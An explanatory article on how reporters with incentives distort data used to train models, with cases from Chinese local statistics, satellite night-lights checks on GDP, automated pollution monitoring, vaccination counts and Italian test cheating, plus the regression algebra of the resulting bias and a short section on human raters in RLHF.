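# Learning from data supplied by reporters with incentives to misreport

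## What does it mean to learn from reporters who gain by misreporting?

Learning from misreported data is the problem of training a statistical model on data from people or organisations that gain or lose depending on what they report. Economists have studied it in company accounts and official statistics, and computer scientists have studied it under headings such as strategic classification and mechanism design. Much of the data that firms and governments use to train models was first reported by someone with a reason to distort it.

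Local officials in China can gain by misreporting economic data. Party officials rise from small districts to cities to provinces, and local economic performance is one of the main criteria for each promotion, perhaps the main one, according to Il Post's *Quanto fidarsi, e non fidarsi, dei dati economici della Cina* (2026). Zhang Jinghua had risen to deputy party chief of Jiangsu province before the Communist Party expelled him in 2022, having found that he "faked economic figures for personal promotion" (Liu, *China corruption*). The party gave no details of what he had changed. In Liaoning province, city and county officials who wanted to advance their careers inflated reported fiscal revenue by at least 20 per cent from 2011 to 2014, according to the provincial governor (Fortune, 2017).

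Suppose an economist trains a model on such a series to forecast revenue. True revenue is 100 throughout, but the published figures are 120 for four years and then drop to 100 when officials stop inflating them. The training data therefore show a 17 per cent fall in revenue that never happened. Officials in China's north-east described the same effect to state media at the time, and Fortune (2015) quotes one who blamed earlier inflated figures for the steepness of the decline then under way.

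The official in this story is a reporter, meaning any person, organisation or AI model that supplies a value someone uses to train or test a model. The true value is the actual quantity, and the report is the quantity the reporter states.

### Training data and reward models

Training data are the examples from which a program works out a rule. Each example has a label, which is the value the rule should predict (such as next year's revenue), and features, which are the values it may use to predict the label (such as this year's revenue or bank lending). In regression, a common way of finding the rule, the program chooses weights on the features so that its predictions come as close as possible to the labels, usually by minimising the sum of squared errors. A test set is a batch of examples that the developer keeps out of training and uses afterwards to measure how well the rule predicts.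 This procedure doesn't require true values, so if the labels are reports, the program learns to predict the reports.

AI assistants depend on reporters too. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers ask people to compare answers. In the process Lambert (2025) outlines in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers start with a language model that can follow a user's questions. Raters read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any answer a single score. They then have the assistant produce answers, score them with the reward model, and adjust the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Lambert writes that professional workforces supply most of the comparisons for the best-known models, though many teams new to the method use judgments from AI models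 instead.

The step from comparisons to scores rests on a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model, which RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* sets out. If answers A and B have scores s(A) and s(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

e^s(A) / (e^s(A) + e^s(B)).

Equal scores imply an even split, and a one-point lead implies that A wins about 73 per cent of the time. Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer the scores from the choices. If two answers are equally good but raters, for some reason of their own, pick the longer one six times in ten, the longer answer gets a fitted lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points, and the assistant's training will favour length.

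### What counts as misreporting

Misreporting means stating a value other than the true one to gain from it. It may be fabrication, where the reporter invents values without observing anything, or shading, where the reporter distorts a value slightly in the favoured direction. Most reporters may shade at the same time. A wrong or surprising number can also have three other causes, each of which calls for different treatment.

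Misreporting for gain differs from honest error, where the report is wrong but not because the reporter gains from it. *Imperfect Accounting and Reporting Bias*, a study of company earnings, models the two separately. A manager observes the firm's true earnings plus some accounting noise, and reports that figure plus a bias she chooses. More data will average out the noise if its mean is zero, but will not remove a bias that every manager shares. In practice the two interact. Noisy accounts make fraud harder to detect and so less risky to commit, but investors also put less weight on noisy earnings, which reduces the gain from misreporting them.

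Another is genuine change, which is a change in the true value made in response to an incentive. An official who is about to miss a growth target can falsify the figure, or he can raise actual growth by building a road. Stanford SCCEI's *How China's GDP Targets Shape Its Economy* finds that each percentage point of shortfall from a local growth target is associated with extra infrastructure investment of about 0.4 per cent of provincial GDP and extra local government debt of about 0.76 per cent. Even if the road is a waste of money, a growth figure that includes it is a true report.

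When misreporting is hard to distinguish from a real change, the test is whether the quantity of interest changed or only the reported number did. Wei (2026), in *Just how far are China's local officials going in falsifying performance data?*, describes how the city of Nanning added 2.83 billion yuan to its 2024 revenue. The city put values on 15 plots of land that three state-owned companies had originally received for free. The companies paid the city fees for the land, the finance department booked the fees as revenue, and the city then returned the money as compensation. One plot went through this cycle as many as 18 times. The payments took place, but they left the city no richer, so this is misreporting. A review of corruption in statistics by U4, an anti-corruption research centre, describes a subtler practice in which politicians adjust the operating procedures under their control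 so that more favourable raw data flow into an indicator, without breaking the statistical method or altering any entries.

Sabotage by an outsider is different again, because a saboteur wants the model to fail and may plant whatever values do the most damage. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction within research on raters. Earlier work on robustness assumes that an adversary manipulates some fraction of the samples, whereas this paper studies raters who each pursue an interest of their own. Anyone trying to clean the data can reason about the direction and limit of an interested reporter's lies, since the reporter has no reason to exaggerate further once it stops helping them. But the liars may not be a small fraction of the reporters, because all of the reporters may have the same interest.

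### Why reporters misreport

*Prior-free Data Acquisition for Accurate Statistical Estimation* (Chen and Zheng, 2018) sorts the research on self-interested data holders by whether the holders care about the cost or effort of supplying data, their privacy, payment where nobody can verify the data, or the result of the analysis. Privacy mainly gives people a reason to withhold data, so we need to separate only three motives for supplying false data.

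*Reward for the number itself.* The official wants the promotion that a high figure brings. Private insurers in the US Medicare programme have a similar reason for upcoding, which means reporting more or graver diagnoses than a patient has to get higher payments. Neither cares what a model might learn from the report. The obvious remedies are to attach less reward to the number or to penalise lying more heavily. Beijing has tried the first. In early 2026 it began a five-month campaign on how officials should understand their performance, which analysts who spoke to the South China Morning Post read as a move away from headline growth.

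A reporter may misreport to steer how the trained model behaves, even if no money changes hands. Suppose a developer sets an assistant's formality, on a scale from 0 to 10, at the average of what five raters ask for. Four ask for 4. The fifth wants 8, and if she says so, the average is 4.8. If she says 10, it is 5.2, which is closer to what she wants. How far she should exaggerate depends on what the others report, and a rater with the opposite taste would exaggerate downwards. Steering therefore need not push all the reports in one direction, whereas a shared reward does.

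A rater who earns a fixed fee per comparison gains by finishing quickly. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) models this temptation with two signals. A good signal of an item's quality takes effort to observe. A poor one takes no effort, is unrelated to quality, and is the same for every rater. Answer length could be such a signal. If all raters judge by length, they will agree perfectly, but their agreement will not be evidence of quality.

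A remedy for one of these motives can be useless against another. Peer prediction is meant to make effort and honesty worthwhile when nobody ever observes the truth. It pays reporters according to how their reports relate to other reporters' reports. But *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) states that the method assumes reporters care only about the payment. This assumption excludes, for example, a reviewer who misstates a restaurant's quality because she wants to send it customers.

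### The reporter's choice

Reward for the number itself fits into one line of algebra. Let t be the true value, r the report, w the reward per unit reported, and k a number that sets how fast the cost of lying grows, whether that cost is the risk of a penalty or the trouble of forging evidence. The reporter chooses r to maximise

w·r − (k/2)(r − t)².

Raising the report by a little more brings in w and adds k(r − t) to the cost. It pays to go on until the two are equal, which happens at

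r = t + w/k.

Suppose true growth is 5 per cent, w is 2 and k is 4. The official gets 10 if he reports the truth. He does best by reporting 5.5, which gets him 11 minus 0.5 for misreporting, or 10.5. Reporting 6 gets him 12 minus 2, or 10, the same as telling the truth, and reporting 7 gets him only 6.

The size of the lie, w/k, does not depend on the true value. Three counties with true growth of 3, 5 and 8 per cent and the same incentives will report 3.5, 5.5 and 8.5. Their ranking and the gaps between them are right, and no figure stands out, but the average is half a point too high. Comparing the reports with one another cannot reveal this error. Detecting it requires an outside measurement of growth, one that the reporters do not control.

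Everybody lies in this model because the penalty curve is flat at the truth, so a small enough lie always gains more than it loses. The official's first hundredth of a point earns him 0.02 and loses him 0.0002. Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024) make the same assumption in a more general form in *Who's Gaming the System?*, and the results depend on it. Suppose instead that telling any lie also carries a fixed penalty, in conscience or in risk. Before this penalty, lying brings the official a net gain of w²/(2k), which is 0.5, so a fixed penalty of 0.6 keeps him honest. A colleague with the same reward but a k of 1 would gain 2 before the penalty, so he still lies, by two full points. The population now has a few reporters who lie a lot instead of many who each shade a little. A search for unusual values has some chance of finding the colleague but almost none of detecting common shading,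 so Chang and colleagues warn against treating gamed values as outliers.

Incentives also differ between reporters, so even the ranking of their reports may mislead. In an example from Chang and colleagues, an insurer with healthy customers has a true diagnosis rate of 5 per cent and reports 10, while an insurer with sicker customers has a true rate of 12 per cent and reports about 14. The first insurer reports the lower rate but overstates it by three times as much.

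Readers can undo equal shading if they know its size. Jiang (2025) works through this case in *Module 4*, a set of lecture notes on company disclosure. Investors who know the manager's incentives deduct exactly w/k from her report and recover the true value. The manager still has to shade, because investors will make the deduction either way, and an honest report would make her firm look worse than it is. If investors are unsure how much she cares about the share price, they can deduct only the average bias, and they have to discount what remains. With the cost parameter and both variances in Jiang's version set to 1, each extra unit of reported value should move the price by only about 0.68. A regression trained on reports alone is in a worse position than these investors, because it can't learn even the average bias from its data.

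The value of w can also depend partly on how the decision-maker uses the report. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) models the report as the natural value plus a term that grows with the weight the decision-maker puts on the report. For example, a bank that starts to lend based on a score gives borrowers a reason to improve the score, so the bank sets part of the reward for distorting it.

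### Campbell's law

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, gave this tendency its best-known statement in the 1970s. He wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for making decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more likely it is to distort the activity it was meant to track. He called these two claims laws. The activity can be distorted even when the indicator is accurate. Soviet factories with targets set by weight, for example, made the largest nails they could, and their output figures could be perfectly accurate even though the country needed different nails.

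Campbell admitted that his evidence was mostly anecdotal, but his comparison of votes and census counts in Chicago is telling. Voting had elaborate precautions and the census had few, yet people widely trusted the census and distrusted the vote counts, rightly in his view. Votes had always decided jobs, money and power, while nobody had used the census figures for political decisions until recently. In the terms of the model, precautions raise k and use raises w, and for the votes the effect of w outweighed that of k.

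### Where reports enter a pipeline

Reports can serve as labels. A regression trained on the three counties' figures will learn to predict reported growth, so its forecasts will overstate actual growth by half a point. When raters compare two answers, the label is their choice. Kleine Buening and colleagues hold the prompts and answers fixed in their model, so a rater can misreport only the choice.

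Reports can also serve as features. US health insurers report their customers' diagnoses to the government, which uses them in a public formula to set the insurers' payments. Such a formula may be accurate on the data used to fit it but become inaccurate in use, because insurers can read it and adjust what they report.

Reports can also make up the test set, where they do damage that is easy to miss. Suppose a developer has two forecasting models, one that predicts true growth exactly and one that predicts reported growth exactly. When tested against the counties' reports, the first is off by half a point every time and the second is never off, so the developer keeps the wrong one. The same can happen with AI assistants. Companies show users two answers and ask which is better. Lambert notes that, depending on the application, they use the replies to train the next model or only to compare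 existing ones. If the same people supply both the training comparisons and the test, a model that learns their shared bias will score higher for it.

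## How far do officials misreport where an outside measurement can check them?

A developer can avoid keeping the wrong model only by testing against values that the reporters did not supply. Economists similarly estimate how much governments misreport by comparing an official series with an outside measurement of the same quantity. A gap between the two proves little by itself, because the outside measurement has its own errors. The gap is stronger evidence of misreporting if it is larger where officials gain more from lying or are less likely to be caught.

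### Night lights and national growth

The light a country gives off at night is a popular outside measurement of its national output. *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space* (Henderson, Storeygard and Weil, 2012) explains how it can supplement official growth figures in countries with poor national accounts. According to *Political entrenchment and GDP misreporting* (Chan, Frey and colleagues, 2019), satellites photograph each place between 20:30 and 22:00 local time, and every cell of about one square kilometre gets a brightness from 0 to 63. The average over a country's cells is a yearly number that its government plays no part in producing.

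Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, uses these images to ask whether autocracies exaggerate their growth more than democracies do. A summary by the Becker Friedman Institute puts the sample at 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, graded by Freedom House's index of political freedom. In simplified form, his regression is

ln(GDP) = b·ln(lights) + c·A + d·A·ln(lights) + a constant for each country and each year,

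where GDP is the reported figure and A runs from 0 for a full democracy to 1 for a full autocracy. The coefficient b is an elasticity: when lights grow by 1 per cent, a democracy's reported GDP grows by b per cent. In a full autocracy it grows by b + d. The term containing d is the interaction term, and d is what Martinez wants to know.

Suppose b is 0.3 and d is 0.105. When lights grow by 10 per cent, a democracy reports growth of 3 per cent and a full autocracy reports 4.05 per cent. If lights follow true output in the same way in both places, the autocracy also grew by 3 per cent and has overstated its growth by 35 per cent. Martinez estimates an overstatement of about that size, which would turn true growth of 2 per cent into reported growth of 2.7 per cent.

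This test assumes that lights and output move together in the same way under every regime. If a country is always darker than others with the same output, its constant in the regression absorbs the difference. But the regression can't correct for a difference in how lights and output move together, and the sensor could create one. Its maximum reading is 63, so once a city centre reaches that level, further growth there raises GDP and leaves the lights unchanged. If more of autocracies' growth happens in such centres, d will be positive even if nobody has misreported. Regan (2025) corrects the images for this ceiling, for light that spills into neighbouring cells and for changes of satellite, and the corrected series predicts local development better than the raw one.

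The elasticity may also vary for reasons unrelated to sensors. *Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement* (2026) shows that, unless the elasticity equals exactly one, it depends on how large the measured areas are and how unevenly activity is spread within them. The paper recommends calibrating lights country by country when the elasticity is not one. *Measuring Quarterly Economic Growth from Outer Space*, however, finds that in emerging and developing economies a 1 per cent change in GDP goes with a 1.55 per cent change in lights, and that this figure varies only somewhat with income and economic structure. That is mildly reassuring for Martinez, though regime type is different from income and economic structure.

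Chan and colleagues make this objection most forcefully. They let each of 132 countries have its own elasticity and get considerably smaller estimates of manipulation than Martinez. However, a country's own elasticity will also reflect any consistent misreporting. An autocracy that has always reported 4.05 when it should have reported 3 gets an elasticity of 0.405, and the regression counts none of its exaggeration as manipulation. One would therefore expect this method to give smaller estimates even if Martinez were right.

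Martinez defends his own interpretation with tests that rival explanations should fail. In the April 2018 version of the paper, he splits GDP into its parts. The extra response to lights appears in investment and government spending, for which statisticians rely on the government's own information, but not in private consumption, exports or imports, which household surveys or trading partners can partly verify. He also looks at poor countries that qualify for grants and cheap loans from the International Development Association, part of the World Bank, as long as their income stays below a threshold, which gives them a reason not to overstate it. In these countries, the extra response appears only after they pass the threshold and lose the aid.

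These tests make sensor error an unlikely explanation, but they do less to rule out that autocracies invest more in things that give off little light. Chinese officials who are about to miss a growth target build roads, as the previous section described, and an unused road still adds to GDP. Martinez checks that changes in the make-up of GDP do not explain his result, but the data for that check come from the same national accounts. Some of the 35 per cent could therefore be genuine growth.

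The size of the overstatement is less certain than its direction for another reason. The 2018 version, with 179 countries and data up to 2008, put the overstatement in the most autocratic regimes at 15 to 30 per cent. Both versions also measure only exaggeration proportional to growth. If officials in autocracies added a flat half point every year, as in the algebra of the last section, a regression on growth rates would show higher average growth for autocracies but no change in their response to lights. Magee and Doces (2015) had estimated that flat difference, which Chan and colleagues put at about one percentage point. Martinez doubts that the difference shows intent, since autocracies may bring electricity to homes at a different pace for the same income.

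If Martinez's correction is even roughly right, official figures give a misleading picture of which countries grew fastest from 1992 to 2008, and by how much. Only 4 of the 20 fastest-growing countries were politically free according to the official figures, compared with 9 after the correction. Official output more than tripled in both China and Myanmar, but on the corrected figures it grew to slightly under two and a half times its starting level. The problem carries over to research that uses official GDP. Alvarez (2024) replaced official GDP with the corrected series in regressions of income on economic freedom and got coefficients 1.1 to 1.62 times as large. Part of that increase comes from the correction itself, because it lowers the figures for countries that lack political freedom, and those countries often lack economic freedom too.

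All these estimates treat democracies as the honest benchmark, so if democracies also exaggerate, autocracies exaggerate by more than estimated. Chan and colleagues find that when a democracy's reported growth exceeds what its lights imply by about 1 per cent, the share of people who intend to vote for the government later rises by about 0.5 per cent. They interpret this as evidence that manipulation wins governments support. This evidence is weaker than Martinez's because voters also reward real growth, and if some real growth doesn't show up in lights, honest reporting would produce the same pattern.

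### The same reporters before and after a change

Comparisons between countries are never fully convincing, because countries differ in too many ways. Better evidence comes from cases where the same reporters keep reporting the same thing but lose control of the measuring instrument or start to earn money from the number they report.

Automated monitoring in China made it possible to check local governments' air pollution reports. The central government had set local governments targets for reducing pollution, rewarded them for meeting the targets, and let them report their own results, as Guojun He explains in VoxDev's *Technology as a tool for governance* (2020). It then automated the monitoring stations, on different days in different cities. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) use a method called regression discontinuity to compare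 reported levels of PM10, a measure of fine particles in the air, just before and just after automation. Traffic, weather and factory output change gradually, so a sudden jump on the day of automation should come from the change in reporting.

Reported PM10 rose by 35 per cent as soon as monitoring was automated and stayed up, so the earlier reports had left out about a quarter of the pollution. *Automating air pollution monitoring* (American Economic Association, 2022) estimates the rise in each of 123 cities, using 654 stations, and finds an average of 28.2 micrograms per cubic metre. More than 70 per cent of the cities had a positive estimate, and in 33 of them it was statistically significant. If no city had misreported, about half the estimates would have been positive and about three would have been significant by chance. Many cities therefore seem to have understated their pollution,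 and an inspector looking for a few rogue ones would have missed most of the misreporting.

The weak point is the assumption that nothing else changed on the day monitoring was automated. The new instruments may read higher than the old ones for technical reasons, which would also produce a lasting jump everywhere. Greenstone and colleagues find more underreporting in cities where true pollution was worse, but a technical fault could also explain this, because an instrument that reads a third too high adds more micrograms in dirtier air. They also find more underreporting in poorer cities, which favours misreporting as the explanation, since there is no obvious reason for a technical fault to vary with income. After automation, residents searched online more often for face masks and air filters, which suggests they had believed the old figures.

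A policy change can also give reporters a reason to inflate a number they have always supplied. In 2003 Kenya abolished primary school fees and began allocating teachers and money to schools by the number of pupils they reported, so head teachers gained from a higher count. Enrolment in the education ministry's records jumped that year. But according to the Center for Global Development's *Seeing Like a State in Africa* (2013), two independent household surveys, answered by parents who had nothing to gain from a higher count, showed no rise.

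The surveys use different methods and give different levels of enrolment, so comparing them with the schools' reports is only reliable for measuring changes. The comparison shows that the schools' bias shifted in 2003, but not what the bias was before then. Some schools may have understated their enrolment while parents were paying fees, and then stopped.

*The political economy of bad data* (Sandefur and Glassman, 2015) compares official records with household surveys across several African countries, including Kenya. It distinguishes between schools that misled their own governments about education and governments that misled foreign donors about vaccination. In the early 2000s, Gavi, an international alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries, began paying governments for each additional child they reported as vaccinated. McQueston (2014), in *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification*,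 summarizes the result as a clear increase in over-reporting after the payments began.

Worldwide figures suggest that the payments explain only part of the gap between official and surveyed coverage. The University of Washington's *global childhood immunization coverage growing at only half the officially reported rate* (2008) summarises a study of the share of children in 193 countries who had received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. From Gavi's launch in 1999 to 2006, official coverage rose from 81 to 90 per cent, while survey estimates rose from 69 to 74. The gap therefore widened from 12 points to 16. Even if the payments caused all of the widening, three quarters of the 2006 gap existed before they began. In later data, official coverage exceeds survey estimates by about as much for other vaccines as for this one. This also suggests causes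 broader than a single payment, although a clinic that inflates its count for one vaccine may well inflate its counts for others.

Surveys also contain errors, because parents forget injections and lose vaccination cards. When the worldwide study appeared, the Center for Global Development said the truth usually lies between the survey and the official record, but agreed that official figures were too high. A more recent post from the Center reports that overestimates and underestimates of vaccination rates used to cancel out, but have stopped doing so over the past few decades, especially in the poorest countries. If the errors were all honest, they would be more likely to keep cancelling out.

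### Prices, taxes and fish

In Argentina, a single national agency was suspected of misreporting. Cavallo (2013), in *Online and Official Price Indexes*, collected daily prices from the website of the largest supermarket in each of five Latin American countries between October 2007 and March 2011. An index built from these prices tracked official inflation well in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, but in Argentina it rose nearly three times as fast as the official index. This comparison assumes that one supermarket's online prices can stand in for everything households buy, including rent and bus fares. The reason to accept that assumption is that the same method worked in the other four countries. Chan and colleagues cite a similar gap for 2011, when the statistics institute reported inflation of about 10 per cent and independent sources put it at 25 per cent or more.

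Martinez cites evidence that Argentine households interpreted the possibly biased figures in a sophisticated way, much as the investors in the last section deduct a manager's expected bias.

China's National Bureau of Statistics has tried to make that deduction itself. It knows that local governments inflate their accounts, and lowers their figures before it publishes national GDP. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *A Forensic Examination of China's National Accounts*, find that from the mid-2000s the bureau took off about 5 per cent of GDP on average. They re-estimate output from value-added tax records and other indicators that local officials find harder to manipulate. By their estimates, the deduction was about right until 2007 or 2008. Local exaggeration then grew but the deduction did not, so official national growth was too high by a little under two percentage points a year from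 then to 2016.

Tax records are an appealing check because a firm that exaggerates its sales has to pay more tax. The estimate requires that the relation between tax and output stayed stable. Better tax enforcement would change that relation and make output seem to grow faster than it did, but this error would hide exaggeration, so it can't explain the finding. The wider debate over Chinese growth is unsettled, and Martinez lists several studies that find no manipulation of the national figures, or even find understatement.

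In *Systematic Distortions in World Fisheries Catch Trends*, Watson and Pauly (2001) divided the oceans into small cells and used a statistical model to predict the catch in each from conditions such as depth and plankton growth. Reported catches in the waters off China were unusually far above the predictions. For 1999, the model predicted a Chinese catch of about 5.5 million tonnes, but China had reported 10.1 million. Official figures showed world catches rising from the late 1980s, but China's share was so large that correcting its figures turned the rise into a decline.

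A gap between a model and a report can mean that the model is wrong. Chinese boats might have fished harder than the model allowed for, or landed species that other fleets throw back. But the timing makes misreporting the more likely explanation. Chinese officials had won promotion for raising output, and when Beijing announced in 1998 that catches should stop growing, the reported catches levelled off almost exactly as ordered.

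### What goes with larger misreporting

The misreporting in these studies is hard to rank by size, because some of the figures are percentages of a growth rate and others are percentages of a level. An autocracy that reports 2 per cent growth as 2.7 per cent overstates its GDP by less than 1 per cent in the first year, but by 7 per cent after doing so for ten years. Among the levels, Chinese air readings were about a quarter too low, official vaccination coverage in 2006 was about a fifth above the surveys, and the Chinese catch was more than four fifths above the model's prediction.

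Small exaggerations can also compound as reports pass up through levels of government. During China's Great Leap Forward, local officials who were afraid to question Mao's production targets made up higher harvest figures, and their superiors exaggerated them further. Chan and colleagues report that the 1958 grain figure was 50 per cent above the actual harvest. Four levels of officials each adding 11 per cent would produce an error of that size. The government relied on the figures when it sold rice abroad, and around 30 million people died in the famine that followed.

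In nearly every case, officials misreport more when the reward for it is stronger. Kenya's school records and China's reported fish catches are the most persuasive examples, because both shifted when the reward changed while the reporters stayed the same. Among autocracies, Martinez finds that the excess response of reported GDP to night lights is larger in the year before an election and in years when growth is low. However, Chan and colleagues found no sign that governments inflate growth when they are unpopular, which is when they would seem to need it most.

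In Martinez's data the excess is also larger where checks on government are weaker, both in countries without an elected legislature and in those without a constitutional court. It is absent in countries that subscribe to the International Monetary Fund's stricter standard for publishing economic data. Countries choose whether to subscribe, so this may be mostly because honest governments are more likely to do so. Published ratings of corruption and transparency do not explain the excess, and later revisions of the GDP figures do not remove it. A model developer therefore can't count on correcting such data by using a country's corruption score or waiting for the final release.

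A data buyer can change both the reward and the check, and Sandefur and Glassman conclude that funding rules and data systems have to be designed together. Gavi dropped its payment scheme and by 2014 was tightening its verification of data. McQueston notes that the World Bank did not find independent verification overly expensive in similar programmes.

### Pressure on US statisticians

Political pressure on a statistical agency is a reason to check its figures, but it isn't evidence that anyone has altered them. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after the bureau published weak job figures and cut its estimates for the two previous months by 258,000. He called the figures rigged but offered no evidence. Revisions of this kind ordinarily happen because many employers answer the bureau's survey late.

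The bureau also checks its survey every year against an outside source, the tax records that employers file for unemployment insurance. In September 2025 it estimated from this comparison that there had been about 911,000 fewer jobs in March than the survey implied, a difference of 0.6 per cent. That is large by the bureau's standards, but honest error is enough to explain it, because the bureau has to use a model to estimate employment at newly opened firms, and it found and published the discrepancy itself.

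U4's review of corruption in statistics lists several forms of political interference, including forcing an agency to publish a more favourable figure than its experts calculated and giving it too little money to produce embarrassing ones. Dismissing a commissioner gives her successor a reason to please the government, which means a higher w in the earlier model. Showing that the successor acted on that reason would require monthly job figures that depart from the tax records in the government's favour by more than they did before the dismissal.

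### Series that nobody can check

Researchers can study misreporting this way only where an outside measurement exists, and misreporting is probably worse where none does. A reporter who knows that somebody can check one number has reason to distort another instead. Martinez's breakdown of GDP suggests that this happens even within a single set of accounts, since the excess is in the parts that only the government sees.

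Researchers' choice of cases creates a bias in the opposite direction. Cavallo focused on Argentina because people already distrusted its inflation figures, and a study that finds misreporting is easier to publish than one that finds accurate figures. On its own, this selection would probably make an average over the published cases overstate misreporting in official statistics as a whole. Nobody can say which of the two effects is larger without checking a random sample of series.

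Outside checks tend to be least accurate where misreporting is most likely. *Aggregation Bias in Proxy Measurement* finds that predictions of output from night lights have larger errors in dimly lit areas, which are often poor and rural, and poorer places misreported more in the Chinese air data. *Social Media Can Suppress or Fuel Misinformation at Its Source* (2025) ranks cities by reported GDP and by night lights, and a city that ranks much higher on GDP than on lights comes under suspicion. This comparison doesn't require a precise elasticity, but it can't detect misreporting if every city inflates its GDP by the same proportion, because neither ranking changes.

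An outside measurement can also become unreliable once officials are judged by it. No official's promotion depended on satellite images in the 1990s, so nobody had a reason to manipulate them. If a government began to promote officials on the brightness of their districts, they would soon install more street lights to raise the measurement. Many series used to train models have no outside measurement at all. Police forces, for example, compile the crime figures by which their commanders are judged, and anyone who suspects those figures can often check only for unusual patterns in the numbers.

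## How does misreporting bias a model trained on the reports?

How much misreporting biases a model depends less on the size of the lies than on whether they vary with the features the model uses. A regression can still find the right effect of a railway on growth if every district overstates its growth by five points. But if only the districts with railways overstate theirs, even by half a point, the estimated effect is half a point too large.

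### Labels that are numbers

Let y be the true value of a label, x a feature, and m the amount the reporter adds, so that the report is y + m. With one feature, least-squares regression gives a slope equal to the covariance of the feature and the label (how far the two rise and fall together) divided by the variance of the feature. Covariances add up, so the slope learned from the reports is

Cov(x, y + m)/Var(x) = Cov(x, y)/Var(x) + Cov(x, m)/Var(x).

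The first term on the right is the slope that the true values would have given. The second is the bias.

When every reporter adds the same amount, m is constant and its covariance with x is zero, so the slope is right and only the intercept is too high. A model trained on reports from the three counties in the first section would therefore forecast too much growth, but its estimate of how much a railway adds to growth would be right.

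Reporters may instead exaggerate in proportion to the truth. If the report is a constant plus λ times the true value, then in a regression with the report as the outcome, the constant goes into the intercept and the slope becomes λ times the true slope, as lecture slides from the University of Toronto show. An exaggeration of 35 per cent, roughly what Martinez estimates for growth in full autocracies, would make every estimated effect on growth 35 per cent too large. Honest error can bias estimates in the opposite direction. Bound, Brown and colleagues compared people's reports of their earnings with Social Security records and found the reports fairly accurate, but the errors tended to fall as true earnings rose. This is like having a λ below one, which shrinks estimated effects on earnings.

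Misreporting does more harm when it is correlated with a feature. Suppose true growth is 2 + 3x, where x is 1 for districts with a railway and 0 for those without. The central government sets growth targets for 80 per cent of the railway districts and 20 per cent of the others, and officials with a target add 2 points to their reports. Railway districts then report 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 6.6 on average, and the others report 2 + 0.2 × 2 = 2.4. A model fitted to these reports gives 2.4 + 4.2x, which overstates the effect of a railway by 1.2 points. It would show an effect of 1.2 points even if railways had none.

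The false railway effect arises because railways and targets tend to be in the same districts, not because railways led any official to lie. A developer who knows which districts have targets can add that as a second feature. The model then learns 2 + 3x + 2 × target, which gives the correct railway effect. But the 2 points associated with a target might be lies or genuine growth from the roads that officials build to meet targets, and the developer can't tell which from the reports.

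Textbooks often treat errors in labels as harmless, which is correct if the errors average zero and are unrelated to the features. Such errors make estimates less precise but do not bias them. *The Relationship Between Crime Reporting and Police* (Levitt, 1998) applies this to crime policy, where a reporting error biases a policy's estimated effect only if the error is related to that policy. Millimet and Parmeter (2019), in *Accounting for Skewed or One-Sided Measurement Error in the Dependent Variable*, criticize researchers for assuming harmless errors without justification, although many errors go mostly in one direction. One-sided errors have a larger average in places where the errors are larger, so they bias a feature's estimated slope if those places also differ in that feature. Errors that go in both directions can vary in size between places and still average zero in each.

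Reporting errors can be one-sided even when nobody is lying. Millimet and Parmeter mention Hurricane Maria, after which Puerto Rico's official death count was 64 in early December 2017, while one independent study estimated 4,645 deaths. Storm damage makes deaths harder to count, so a model trained on official counts would probably underestimate how many people the worst storms kill.

### Class size in southern Italy

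Misreporting by Italian teachers produced a false effect of this kind in data that researchers otherwise had good reason to trust. *In a Small Moment* (Angrist, Battistin and Vuri, 2017) examines whether children learn more in smaller classes. Comparing small classes with large ones is unreliable because their schools differ in other ways, so the paper uses a rule that capped primary classes at 25 pupils, or 27 after a reform. Under the cap of 25, a year group of 25 normally makes one class, but one more child should split it into two classes of 13. Year groups just above and below the cap are otherwise much alike, so a jump in test scores at the cap should come from class size. The data covered about 140,000 second-grade and fifth-grade classes over three school years.

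With this method, the estimated gain in maths scores from having ten fewer pupils in a class was 0.129 standard deviations in southern Italy and 0.042 in the North and Centre. Readers could easily have attributed the larger gain in the South to poverty, since poorer children may benefit more from a teacher's attention.

But the scores came from the schools' own teachers, who supervised the national tests and then copied the pupils' answers by hand onto machine-readable forms, usually after hours and without extra pay. Angrist and colleagues flagged classes with suspicious results, such as very high averages, little spread, few blanks or many similar answer patterns. They flagged 14 per cent of second-grade maths classes in the South and 2 per cent elsewhere. Adding ten pupils to a class lowered the flagged share in the South by 4.7 percentage points. Angrist and colleagues suggest this is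 because several teachers usually share the copying for a large class and so watch one another.

The testing agency had also sent outside monitors to about a fifth of schools, or groups of schools under one administration, chosen at random. In the South, monitors lowered the flagged share in maths by 6.2 percentage points and maths scores by 0.18 standard deviations. The researchers could now estimate the effects of class size and manipulation together, using the cap as a source of variation in class size and the monitors as a source of variation in manipulation. The estimated class-size effect in the South disappeared, with ten more pupils changing maths scores by +0.006 standard deviations (standard error 0.044).

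These numbers fit the bias formula. The joint estimate puts the effect of manipulation on a class's maths score at 2.88 standard deviations. Multiplying this by the 4.7 points gives 0.135, slightly more than the whole apparent benefit of smaller classes. An effect of 2.88 is implausibly large, which Angrist and colleagues attribute to mistakes in their flag. If the flag misses some classes with manipulated scores and includes some without, it makes the 4.7 too small and the 2.88 too large by the same factor, so the product is still right. This holds only if the flag's mistakes do not depend on class size or monitoring.

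A simpler comparison supports the same conclusion. In southern schools without a monitor, reducing class size by ten pupils raised maths scores by 0.143 standard deviations. In those with a monitor, the estimated increase was 0.035 standard deviations, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

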